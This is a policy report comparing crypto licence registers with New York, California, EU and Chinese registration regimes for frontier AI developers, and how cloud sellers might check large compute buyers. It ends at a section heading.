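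The customer enters the friend's wallet address and selects Coinbase as the recipient's exchange. At this point the Dutch exchange relies mainly on what the customer says, although blockchain-tracing software may provide some independent evidence. If the software links the address to another exchange, the Dutch exchange should stop and ask the customer to explain. The friend may have copied the wrong address, or the customer may be hiding the real destination.

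"Coinbase" is a brand, so the exchange next has to find the right company. For a recipient in France, that is Coinbase Luxembourg S.A., which Luxembourg's financial regulator authorised under MiCA in June 2025. The ESMA file lists trading names and websites next to legal names, so the exchange can match the brand to the company. An address that differs from Coinbase's by one letter would suggest an impostor.

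The exchange copies the company's LEI from the ESMA file and looks it up in GLEIF's database. The legal name and country should match in both records, and GLEIF's record should show that the company is still operating. If the LEI belongs to a different Coinbase company, the exchange has the wrong row or the wrong entity. If the LEI has lapsed, the exchange should ask for current details but need not assume anything is wrong.

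The exchange then returns to the ESMA file and checks that the entry shows an authorisation date, no withdrawal date and no measures against the company. A program can search the file almost instantly, but the information may be a week old. For a large transfer, it would be sensible to check the Luxembourg regulator's list as well, since ESMA warns that changes to national registers take time to appear in its file.

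The entry should also include code a, for custody, because Coinbase will hold the bitcoin for the friend. All four Luxembourg records in the spring 2026 analysis included this code. The entry should list France among the countries where the company intends to provide services. If the code or France is missing, a different company in the group may serve French customers, and the exchange should ask Coinbase which one before proceeding.

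TRUST connects the Dutch exchange to Coinbase's server. Each member sets up its software with its legal name and LEI, and 21 Analytics' *Configure your VASP* warns that the LEI must match the one the firm gave TRUST when it joined. The exchange can compare Coinbase's LEI from TRUST with the one in the ESMA file. If they differ, the exchange may be about to send data to a different Coinbase company from the one it just checked.

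The two servers then check each other's certificates, as they do every time they connect. 21 Analytics' *Obtaining Certificates for TRUST* explains that a member can order one certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and use it for both incoming and outgoing connections. If a certificate has expired or belongs to another domain, the connection should fail before any customer data leaves the exchange. An expired certificate may just mean someone forgot to renew it, but the exchange should still wait for a new one.

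The Dutch exchange must still decide whether Coinbase is a fit counterparty. If it has vetted Coinbase before and has seen no new warning signs, it can rely on that work. If it has never dealt with Coinbase, someone has to read about the company's owners, controls and past penalties, which is likely to take far longer than all the database searches. Either way, the exchange must screen the friend's name against sanctions lists for this transfer. It can then send the data, followed by the bitcoin.

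## How well do the crypto registers work?

The Dutch exchange's search was easy because Coinbase has an EU licence and ESMA publishes the details. Not every exchange is on a list like this, because many countries have not followed FATF's instruction to license or register their crypto firms. A firm with a licence in one country may also serve customers in another where it has none.

### How many countries license crypto firms?

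For its July 2026 update, FATF (2026) surveyed the 205 jurisdictions in its global network, and 147 reported on themselves. Nobody verified their answers. FATF also compiled the results of 149 formal assessments, in which reviewers rated a jurisdiction's laws against the standard.

Of the 130 jurisdictions that answered the licensing questions and neither ban VASPs entirely nor plan to, 95 (73%) require VASPs to have a licence or registration, but only 76 (58%) have ever issued one. The other 19 have a law but no firms on the register, so a search there finds nothing, whether or not the firm is honest.

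In 2025, 65% of respondents had issued a licence or registration, so the new figure looks like a step backwards. FATF's counts show that it isn't:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a licence or registration and has issued one | 76 | 76 |
| Requires one but has not issued any | 20 | 19 |
| Is preparing a law | 17 | 17 |
| None of these | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 117 | 130 |

The percentage fell because more jurisdictions answered, and nearly all the increase was among those with no law. But the number that had issued a licence did not rise.

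The formal assessments are less favourable than the survey. Reviewers found that 59 of 149 jurisdictions (40%) satisfactorily require VASPs to be licensed or registered, and that 58 do not meet this part of the standard at all. Only the Bahamas fully complies with all of FATF's requirements for countries on crypto. Timing explains some of the gap, since a few of the ratings date from 2020 and countries have passed laws since. But FATF also found some of the survey answers confusing. Some countries said they had inspected VASPs but had never licensed or registered one. The assessments are better evidence of whether a law meets the standard, but the survey is more up to date.

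Counting countries probably makes the problem look bigger than it is for a typical transfer. FATF also publishes a table of its members and other places with a lot of crypto activity, which together account for about 97% of the global market. Most report having a licensing law, apart from those that ban VASPs. Kenya, Panama and Ukraine were still working on one, and Vietnam had none.

Decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain does much of the work of an exchange, is much harder to license. FATF's standard applies if somebody controls the service, but authorities struggle to identify who does. Only four jurisdictions require such services to be licensed or registered, and only two have licensed or registered any.

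Travel Rule laws are more common than working licence registers. The share of respondents with these laws rose from 73% (85 of 117 jurisdictions) to 83% (91 of 109), but this overstates the progress because the number of respondents fell. If it had stayed at 117, 91 jurisdictions would have been 78%.

Enforcement is weaker than the July update's summary suggests. According to the summary, "almost half" of these jurisdictions have taken no action on the Travel Rule, but the count in the body of the document is 55 of 91, or 60%. The body's figure is safer to use because it comes with a count. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for authorities to have acted on them. Whatever the reason, an exchange about to send a customer's home address abroad has little reason to be reassured by a Travel Rule law in the receiving country, because quite possibly no authority there has ever acted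 against a firm for breaking it.

### Firms licensed somewhere else

FATF calls a VASP offshore when it serves customers outside the jurisdiction where it is incorporated or located. It lets other countries decide whether such a firm also needs a licence from them. In the July survey, 50 of 114 jurisdictions required a licence or registration only from firms created or located there, while 39 also required one from some offshore firms.

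Suppose an exchange based in the Seychelles serves customers in two other countries and appears on neither country's register. If the first country licenses only local firms, the exchange may be operating lawfully there. If the second requires a licence from anyone who serves its residents, the exchange is breaking the law there. Neither register search finds the exchange, so whoever runs the searches has to know each country's rules to tell the two cases apart.

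It also has to know whom the firm really serves, and the firm may lie about that. The exchange OKX, one of the world's largest, operated through a Seychelles-based company called Aux Cayes Fintech. According to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026), OKX actively sought American customers despite its official policy of blocking them, and knew that it had to register with FinCEN. Its staff advised some customers on how to get around the ban with false information. The company pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. A search of FinCEN's list would have correctly found no registration, but anyone who believed OKX's policy would have assumed it did not need one.

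Regulators look for other signs that a firm is targeting their residents, such as support for local payment methods, sponsorship of local events, paid influencers and an app with many local reviews. A careful exchange could check for the same signs, but this is slower than searching a register and the result is easier to dispute.

### The right entry for the wrong company

Large crypto businesses often consist of many companies, and the one with the licence may not hold a customer's account. France's financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions, has asked a French VASP about customers and been told that another branch of the group served them. In several cases the related company was in a country that regulated VASPs weakly or not at all.

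Spain's unit has had the same reply. In its case, the supposed foreign branch turned out to be an independent company that only processed data. The company had no VASP licence in its own country and disputed the Spanish unit's right to ask it for customer information.

A careful exchange could find the French company's licence, confirm the LEI and send a customer's details, even though the recipient's account was with a company the exchange had never checked. Comparing LEIs between the register and the Travel Rule directory would not show which company in the group serves which customers.

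An unlicensed firm can also hide behind a licensed one. In Estonia, an offshore VASP posed as a private individual to open an account at a licensed VASP. The trading was too fast and regular for a person, and the email addresses of several such supposed individuals contained the name of an automated trading platform. Estonia's financial intelligence unit later confirmed that the platform's operator had no licence anywhere. If another exchange had received a transfer from one of these accounts and looked up the Estonian VASP, it would have found a genuine licence. The Estonian VASP later lost that licence, though FATF does not say whether this case was the reason.

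Binance, the world's largest exchange, let trading firms open subaccounts for their own clients without adequate controls. Two other exchanges, Suex and Garantex, operated inside Binance through such subaccounts. The US Treasury has sanctioned both.

Supervisors have also seen foreign firms enter a market by buying a VASP that already had a licence or registration. The buyer never goes through the original examination, and the company's register entry may look the same as before. FATF recommends requiring approval for substantial changes in shareholders, which would close this gap if every authority enforced it. FATF sees a higher risk in places with many dormant firms that a buyer can revive. An exchange can protect itself by checking whether a firm's owners have changed since it was licensed.

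Authorities do sometimes act against registered firms. FATF describes a case in which regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi shared information and uncovered governance failures and unlicensed activity across both jurisdictions. This led to a cancelled registration, large penalties and sanctions on individuals, but until then a search of the register would have shown a valid registration.

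### The EU register after the deadline

The EU has tried to reduce the uncertainty by requiring a licence from almost all crypto firms. *Kryptofirmaer mangler vigtig licens og tvinges til at lukke* (Jensen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper Børsen, reported that only 244 firms, about 12% of the EU's crypto businesses, had one when the transitional period ended on 1 July 2026. More than 1,700 others faced possible closure, but that figure was a warning on the day of the deadline, not a count of firms that later closed.

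Finance Magnates counted 323 active legal entities in ESMA's file by 18 August, about a third more than Jensen's figure for the start of July. The two counts may differ in method, but an increase is plausible because some licences probably took a while to reach the file. A firm's absence from the file in the first weeks of July was therefore weaker evidence that it had no licence than the strict deadline suggested.

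Slow regulators added to the problem. In August, Denmark's financial regulator admitted that it had missed legal deadlines for handling MiCA applications (Oxvig, 2026, *Finanstilsynet erkender brud på EU-regler*). In December 2025, ESMA had told national authorities to treat "last minute" applications with considerable caution, even if applicants had to wind down their services while they waited. A firm can therefore be missing from the register because it failed the examination, applied too late or is waiting for the regulator to finish processing its application. It may not carry on as normal in any of these cases, but the reasons have quite different implications for how trustworthy it is.

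Firms without a licence also had some time to leave the EU market. A week before the deadline, ESMA (2026) said that they must immediately stop advertising to EU customers and taking on new ones, but could continue to hold customers' crypto-assets only for as long as an orderly exit required. ESMA advised their customers to move their assets to an authorised firm or a private wallet.

This advice created an awkward case for the authorised firms. Suppose a customer of an unlicensed exchange followed it in July and tried to transfer bitcoin to a licensed one. The licensed exchange would have searched the register for the sending exchange and not found it. If it refused all transfers from unlisted firms, the customer would have been stuck with the company that ESMA wanted them to leave. A sensible policy would accept the assets after the usual checks on the customer, but refuse to send any back.

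A firm's presence in the file also doesn't prove that it is currently authorised. Of the 330 rows in the August version, Finance Magnates removed two with withdrawn licences and one with an authorisation date still in the future. A program that searched only for a firm's name would have accepted all three. That is a low error rate, but the search is supposed to catch firms that have given up or lost their licences. The program can avoid these errors by also checking the dates in the file.

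Another gap, which has no such remedy, is that the file lists a firm's services and countries separately, without showing which service the firm intends to offer in which country. In the earlier example, the Dutch exchange could confirm from the file that Coinbase's Luxembourg company is allowed to hold crypto-assets for customers and that it intends to serve France. To find out whether the company intends to hold crypto-assets for customers in France, the exchange would have to ask Coinbase or the regulator in Luxembourg.

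ESMA's file of non-compliant firms may not help either, because a firm that ignored the July deadline could be missing from both files.

A public register may even help impostors. Someone can copy a licensed exchange's details from ESMA's file onto a new website, creating what regulators call a clone firm, and a victim who looks up the name will find a genuine entry. An ordinary customer can only check the site's web address against the entry, while another exchange can also check certificates. FATF reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has driven the takedown of more than 1,000 scam websites as part of its action against offshore VASPs, but does not say how many were clones.

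### Do registers reduce harm?

These failures would matter less if there were good evidence that registers reduce crime overall, but FATF's July update does not provide it. The update measures what governments do, by counting laws, licences, inspections and enforcement actions. Of the 95 jurisdictions that require a licence or registration, 77 have inspected VASPs and 67 have taken enforcement or other administrative action against them. The update does not measure whether money laundering fell as a result, or whether exchanges in those countries can check each other any faster.

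According to the March report on offshore firms, TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain data, told FATF of preliminary signs that offshore VASPs may have much more exposure to illicit activity than regulated local ones. FATF gives no figures. TRM also publishes a guide for regulators on finding unregistered VASPs with blockchain analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Even if the difference between licensed and unlicensed firms is large, licensing may not be the cause. Criminals prefer exchanges that ask customers few questions, and those exchanges have good reason to avoid being examined by a regulator. The licensed firms could therefore have been cleaner before they applied. A better test would compare the same firms before and after they got a licence, and the EU's deadline has produced a few hundred firms that could be studied this way.

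India's experience suggests that rules can also push customers beyond regulators' reach. In 2022 India introduced a tax on income from crypto transfers, along with a 1% tax that exchanges typically had to deduct from each transfer. Analyses by regulated Indian firms indicate that a significant share of trading then moved to unregistered offshore exchanges. These firms were losing business to the offshore exchanges, so they were not neutral. Although the cause was a tax, a costly licensing regime could have a similar effect if customers can easily reach exchanges that ignore it.

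Registered Indian exchanges have nevertheless been useful to the authorities. Several noticed unusual deposits from offshore wallets and reported them. India's financial intelligence unit traced the money to scam compounds abroad and helped disrupt the channel. The exchanges made these reports mainly because of the duties that come with registration, such as monitoring customers and reporting suspicions, and a public list of names alone would not have produced them.

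Registers may also do little to speed up the hardest checks. When authorities ask an offshore VASP for information, it may refer them to another company in another country, and some requests have taken up to a year. In one case, an offshore exchange told German investigators looking for a drug dealer's crypto-assets, worth about €800,000, that they needed legal assistance from one European country and then, for a related account, from another. The assets had come from an account in the name of the dealer's mother, opened with identity documents from a neighbouring country but used only from German internet addresses. After a German court ordered the seizure, it took about four months and a lot of correspondence to get the assets. The investigators could not have learned whose account it was from the exchange's licence status.

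Nigeria's securities regulator had more success with a confidential channel. Foreign counterparts told it, through Nigeria's financial intelligence unit and the Egmont Group, a global network of such units, who owned several offshore VASPs. This helped investigators link real names to wallets they already suspected.

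## Which AI developers can already be looked up, and what does the entry mean?

AI developers have no equivalent of ESMA's public file, which lists the crypto firms that hold a licence and what each licence covers. The closest thing in the United States will be a list of large frontier developers that New York must publish under section 1428 of its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. EU law provides for a list of powerful models, and China publishes a list of AI services. California requires developers to publish safety documents but keeps no list.

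### Who has to file in New York

The text published by the New York State Legislature bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. This wording dates from 3 April 2026 and was still the latest version on 18 June, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

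A developer does not need an office in New York to fall under the law. The bill on the New York State Senate website defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else for use, so a Californian company with customers in New York would presumably have to file.

The $500 million revenue threshold for filing leaves out some of the firms that a cloud company would most like to look up. A start-up with no sales could raise $3 billion from investors and spend most of it on a training run far above 10^26 operations. Because investment is not revenue, the start-up would not have to file unless its affiliates, such as a parent company, had enough revenue.

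Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI, as is Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium for researchers. The definition of a developer excludes government bodies.

### What the statement contains

A large frontier developer has to give the state:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
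- its larger owners
- a first, second and third contact, with the first responsible for answering questions from government

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, including people who hold their shares through someone else, and anyone who held such a stake in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more.

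A subsidiary of a listed company would therefore name its parent and probably nobody else. A listed company without a majority owner would have no one to name. Little information is lost for companies listed in the United States, because securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% disclose their stakes. The rule for private companies matters more and is easier to get around. Twenty investors with 4.9% each could own 98% of a developer without any of them appearing in its statement.

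Even so, New York's statement covers owners who are people as well as those that are legal entities, while GLEIF traces ownership only through legal entities. Section 1428 does not require an LEI, a company registration number or the names of the developer's models, but the state office that receives the statements could add any of these, because the law lets it decide what else the form must contain.

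A statement lasts two years, but the developer has to renew it sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A private developer that takes on a new 5% investor would probably have to file again, and AI companies raise money often. The law sets no specific deadline for filing the update, so a statement could be out of date for a while before anyone could call it late.

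The state also divides the cost of running the system among developers in "pro rata shares", but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. If only a handful of companies file, each may pay a lot.

### What happens to a developer that does not file

After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of the costs. A developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus that share. A full year's penalty is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

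The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The intention is clear enough, though a developer's lawyers might try to exploit the undefined term.

The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes certain false statements about risk, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A disclosure statement seems to be a document that a developer must transmit, so failing to submit one might bring the larger penalties too. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the larger penalties to registration but doesn't explain how.

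Smaller frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers.

### Permission without a test

A developer meets all the requirements of section 1428 by filling in the form honestly and paying its share. The section is a little like a licensing rule, because a developer may not operate without a filing, but it gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement that is complete and true. Nobody has to examine whether the developer's models are safe, its managers are competent or its owners are criminals.

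The same department, the New York Department of Financial Services, licenses crypto firms but not AI developers. A crypto business generally needs the department's BitLicense to serve New Yorkers, and the department can reject applicants. Blockworks reported in *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* that the department proposed charging licence holders for their supervision, with penalties for not paying that included suspension or loss of the licence.

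An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, came closer to a test. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also criticised its broad obligations for lacking "adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole text and removed the "unreasonable risk" test.

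The amended law does impose safety duties outside section 1428. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things:

- how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- what it does to reduce that risk
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

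The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months.

But the developer sets its own thresholds, and the law contains no minimum standard that the framework has to meet. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can sue them for breaking their frameworks, and a vague commitment is harder to enforce than a strict limit.

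### Has the list appeared?

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, is responsible for all this. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to use it. Two days after the launch, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal was behind a login and that the state's announcement did not name any company that had registered. New York does not have to publish the list until January, when the rest of the law takes effect.

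The law also lets DIGIT make detailed rules but sets no deadline for them. Bot Mutiny's account of the launch, which draws on the governor's announcement and the department's page for developers, mentions none, and neither does EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

DIGIT will probably have little capacity to check filings at first. Its first full-time hire came only in September, about seven weeks before the portal opened (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act and was still recruiting for it, EconoTimes reported. Developers may still take the department seriously. The law firm Jones Walker points to its reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity, and another firm, Alston & Bird, notes that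 the act extends the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance.

New York is also setting up a centre that will test frontier AI systems independently. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reported that a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others would support it. The RAISE Act does not make a developer's filing depend on the centre's results. If the centre publishes them, though, a cloud company could learn more about a developer from them than from the list.

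### What the list will show

The law requires DIGIT to publish "a list of large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements", without their contact details. A list of company names would be enough to comply, but DIGIT could also publish addresses and owners, since the law excludes only contact details.

Dates would make the list much more useful. A developer that filed in January 2027 and never renewed would still count as having filed after its statement expired in January 2029. Without a filing date or a status, a reader could not tell its entry from a current one. GLEIF and ESMA both publish dates for this reason.

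A company's presence on the list will still be fairly good evidence of its size. A company that files must pay fees, report to the state and risk million-dollar penalties, so a small company has little reason to pretend to be a large frontier developer. FinCEN's old list of money transmitters was easier to abuse, because a dubious business could file at little cost and look official.

The list will be worse at exposing impostors. An impostor writing to a cloud company will use a listed developer's real name, and the published list will contain no phone number or email address to compare. Leaving out these details protects developers' contacts from fraudsters and salespeople, but a cloud company will have to find another way to reach the real developer.

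A company may be missing from the list because it has too little revenue, its model is below the computing power threshold, it has no frontier model in New York, or it is breaking the law. The list does not show which reason applies. A cloud company could rule out some of them by asking for the customer's financial accounts or checking its own records of how much computing power the customer used.

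The list also won't show how a developer has behaved. The law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028 DIGIT must produce an annual report on incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined. DIGIT can pass individual reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulation platform to share them with other states. A cloud company would not see the individual reports. ESMA's register, by contrast, must show certain measures against a crypto firm for five years.

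### California and Illinois

California legislated first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amendments to its RAISE Act copied much of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

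California has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but no disclosure statement or list of developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services handles oversight and receives confidential reports of incidents and risk assessments. It does not approve a developer's framework before a model comes out.

An outsider who wants to know whether a company is a large frontier developer under California law has to look for a framework on the company's website. This works well for famous companies, but anyone can post a convincing document, so it works badly for unfamiliar ones. If the website has no framework, the outsider has to guess whether the company is exempt or in breach.

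Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which will take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. A developer that works nationally may soon have to deal with several state offices, and a cloud company would have to check each state's arrangements separately.

### The EU lists models

The EU AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so the well-funded start-up that does not have to file in New York would have to notify the EU if it put its model on the EU market.

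Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify before training ends. The rule can therefore alert an authority to a model that nobody has used yet, whereas most crypto registers rely on applications from companies that are ready to do business.

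In its notification, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. These decisions classify the model, but the provider does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

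Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act does not specify which details the list must include. To look up a customer by name, a cloud company would need the list to identify each model's provider, and it would still have to match that provider to the legal entity that placed the order.

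A model appears on the list because it is powerful enough to worry the Commission, so being listed does not mean being approved. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself, fine providers and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. An entry shows that a provider has these duties, but not whether it fulfils them.

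The Commission also publishes a list naming the companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August 2025 it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta had refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company can comply with the Act by other means, so its absence from the list does not show that it has breached the Act.

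### China examines services before launch

China's system, which it calls filing, is the closest to licensing of the AI regimes here. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots.

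The provider applies to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It submits documents about the model, its training data, its safety measures and the results of the provider's own tests. Local officials review the application, and the national regulator makes the final decision. If the service fails, the provider must fix the problems before launching it to the public.

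A technical standard from February 2024 gives an idea of the tests. It required providers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The first risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. An entry on the Chinese list is therefore evidence that a service passed an official examination, mostly of its public output, but poor evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

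Anyone can read the regulator's list, which gives the name of the service, the company that filed it, its province and the date. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024. Services that only build on a model that has already been filed can use a simpler local registration.

The list names both the company and the service, so it is the easiest to use for a counterparty check, although a foreign cloud company would have to match the Chinese names to its own records. The list would miss some large compute buyers. A Chinese company that trains a powerful model only for research, internal use or customers abroad does not offer a service to the mainland public, so it has nothing to file under these measures.

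### The regimes side by side

The table starts with the regime closest to a licence.

| Regime | Who has to act | What the public list names | Official examination | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing for generative AI services | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Service and company | Yes, before public launch | Anyone can read the list |
| EU: notification of models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Model | Of the classification only; no approval before release | The Commission must publish the list |
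| New York: disclosure statement | Large frontier developers active in the state | Company | The law requires none | The state must publish the list from January 2027 |
| California: published framework and reports | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No list | None before release | Only on each company's website |

New York's system is hard to classify because developers that don't file face consequences like those for operating without a licence, but the filing itself is more like a routine administrative notice. The nature of the filing matters more to someone relying on an entry, because the threat of a penalty makes a developer more likely to be listed but doesn't make it any safer.

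ESMA's file gives a crypto exchange confirmation that an authority examined a particular company and permitted it to provide particular services. None of the four gives a cloud company the same confirmation. China comes close, but it examines one service at a time.

### Proposals for something closer to a licence

In September, Hochul suggested that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported, and Bot Mutiny quotes her office's promise to "continue exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act". A kill-switch rule would make the state's filing more like a licence only if someone had to check that the switch worked before the developer could operate. DIGIT probably could not introduce that check by itself, because its existing powers let it make rules to carry out the act and require more reporting and publication, but do not mention approving or refusing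 developers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much stronger system. Legislation would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. A developer with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could stop a training run it considered too risky, but Amodei does not want a general pause.

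This plan would let officials refuse approval, which New York's law does not. But they would be approving or refusing a training run, so the approval would be closer to a building permit than to a builder's licence. A public register based on the plan might list approved runs. That would be useful to a cloud company, which could ask a customer for the approval covering a particular order, but it might also reveal to competitors what each developer was about to build.

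According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. Legislators could spare small companies with a revenue threshold like New York's, but that would also exempt a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales. A threshold based only on computing power would avoid this, and anyone who can pay for a training run large enough to meet it can probably pay for an assessment.

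Reason Foundation's complaint about official discretion also applies here, more strongly than it did to New York's original bill. An authority licensing a crypto exchange can look at its capital, staff and controls, but an official deciding whether to stop a training run must judge a model that does not exist yet, without tests that everyone accepts. Companies would want to know in advance what would get a run refused, and it is not clear that anyone could tell them.

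The crypto registers suggest a more practical worry, which is delay. Some countries require a licence or registration but have never issued one, and Denmark's regulator fell behind with its applications. A slow crypto regulator mostly holds up the firms that apply to it, but a slow AI regulator could leave thousands of expensive chips idle, and it would be under great pressure to approve whatever was in the queue.

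## How do sellers of computing power check large buyers?

A cloud company can check a large customer itself, without waiting for an official list of AI developers. Banks have long had to check their customers. Microsoft and some AI researchers suggested the same for sellers of computing power, and Egan and Heim worked out the idea in detail in 2023.

### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim would exempt most cloud customers and apply the check only to those whose projects needed about as much computing power as the training of GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time. By one estimate GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so customers that large could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly. It might lower the threshold if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, or raise it if society got better at coping with such models.

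Many contracts state the total amount of computing power in advance. If a customer bought it bit by bit, the seller would keep a running count and start the check before the customer reached the threshold. It would then ask for:

- the company's name, legal form, registered office and proof of incorporation
- a tax number or another unique identifier
- the names of its directors, board members and senior managers
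- the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners
- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer would sublet it

A beneficial owner here is anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. New York's disclosure statement uses a lower ownership threshold of 5% for private developers.

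The seller would compare the customer's answers with government registries at home and abroad. After the customer started work, the seller would keep checking that it was using the chips as it had said it would.

Sellers would have to tell the government about any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include an appearance on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of money, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day had needed. An honest frontier developer could make such a request for each new generation of models, so officials would have to treat a report only as a reason to look into the customer.

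Egan and Heim wanted the US Department of Commerce to design the scheme with industry and then enforce it. They drew a warning about enforcement from banking, where American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985 and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, though customers also tried harder to avoid being reported.

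### What the seller can see

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and usually how the customer wants them connected. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that sellers could probably use this kind of information to work out how much computing power a customer has used and roughly what type of work it was used for, such as training a large model or running a finished one. They could do so without reading the customer's code or data.

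The seller can't tell what data the customer is training on, or whether the customer has tested the model for a particular danger. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hoped that a later version of the technology would let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. They also warned that customers might disguise one type of work as another.

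One example of enforcement is a seller refusing access to customers who have no AI developer licence, though most places don't issue one.

### What 10^26 operations would cost

Suppose a developer wants to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations and rents chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

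1. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
2. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 69 million chip-hours.

On 100,000 chips, the work would take 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million, so the seller would notice the order.

If the seller assumed that its chips always ran at full speed when it converted chip-hours into operations, though, it would count 2.5 × 10^26 operations for the same job and think the customer had reached New York's threshold, when the true figure was 4 × 10^25. Overcounting is better than undercounting because it leads to an early check instead of a missed one.

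### Splitting the order

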